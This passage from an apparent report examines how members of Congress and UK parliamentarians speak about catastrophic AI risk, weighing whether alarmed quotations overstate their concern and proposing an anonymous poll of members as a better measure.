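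The opposing argument is that dramatic remarks attract far more attention than their number deserves. Krishnamoorthi's and Tokuda's remarks from one afternoon in June 2025 appeared in Transformer, in the survey, and on the If Anyone Builds It web page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, which accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence. Someone who read all three could easily think that Congress talked about little besides catastrophic risk. The web page has more than a dozen alarmed quotations from politicians but doesn't give the number who had said nothing. In one quotation, the speaker refuses to vote for "the development of skynet," but the rest of the sentence is about protecting the right of states to regulate AI.

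Politicians can also benefit from sounding alarmed. Foster said his constituents often named AI as one of their top issues. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* concluded that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, and noted that some critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the industry. A popular warning can still be sincere. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda spoke when such talk had much less appeal, more than a year before the alarm of September 2026. UK members had also been making speeches about superintelligence for months before that alarm, some of them with help from campaign groups.

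Hearings probably understate how many members see a serious danger, since many of those behind the letter and the September statements had never raised one in a well-known session. Hearings probably also exaggerate how high a priority the danger is for Congress as a whole, as the stalled bills and the Republican lunch suggest. An anonymous poll of members would be a more direct test than another count of transcripts. Researchers could ask members how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they would give up to prevent one, then compare the answers with what the same people had said in public.
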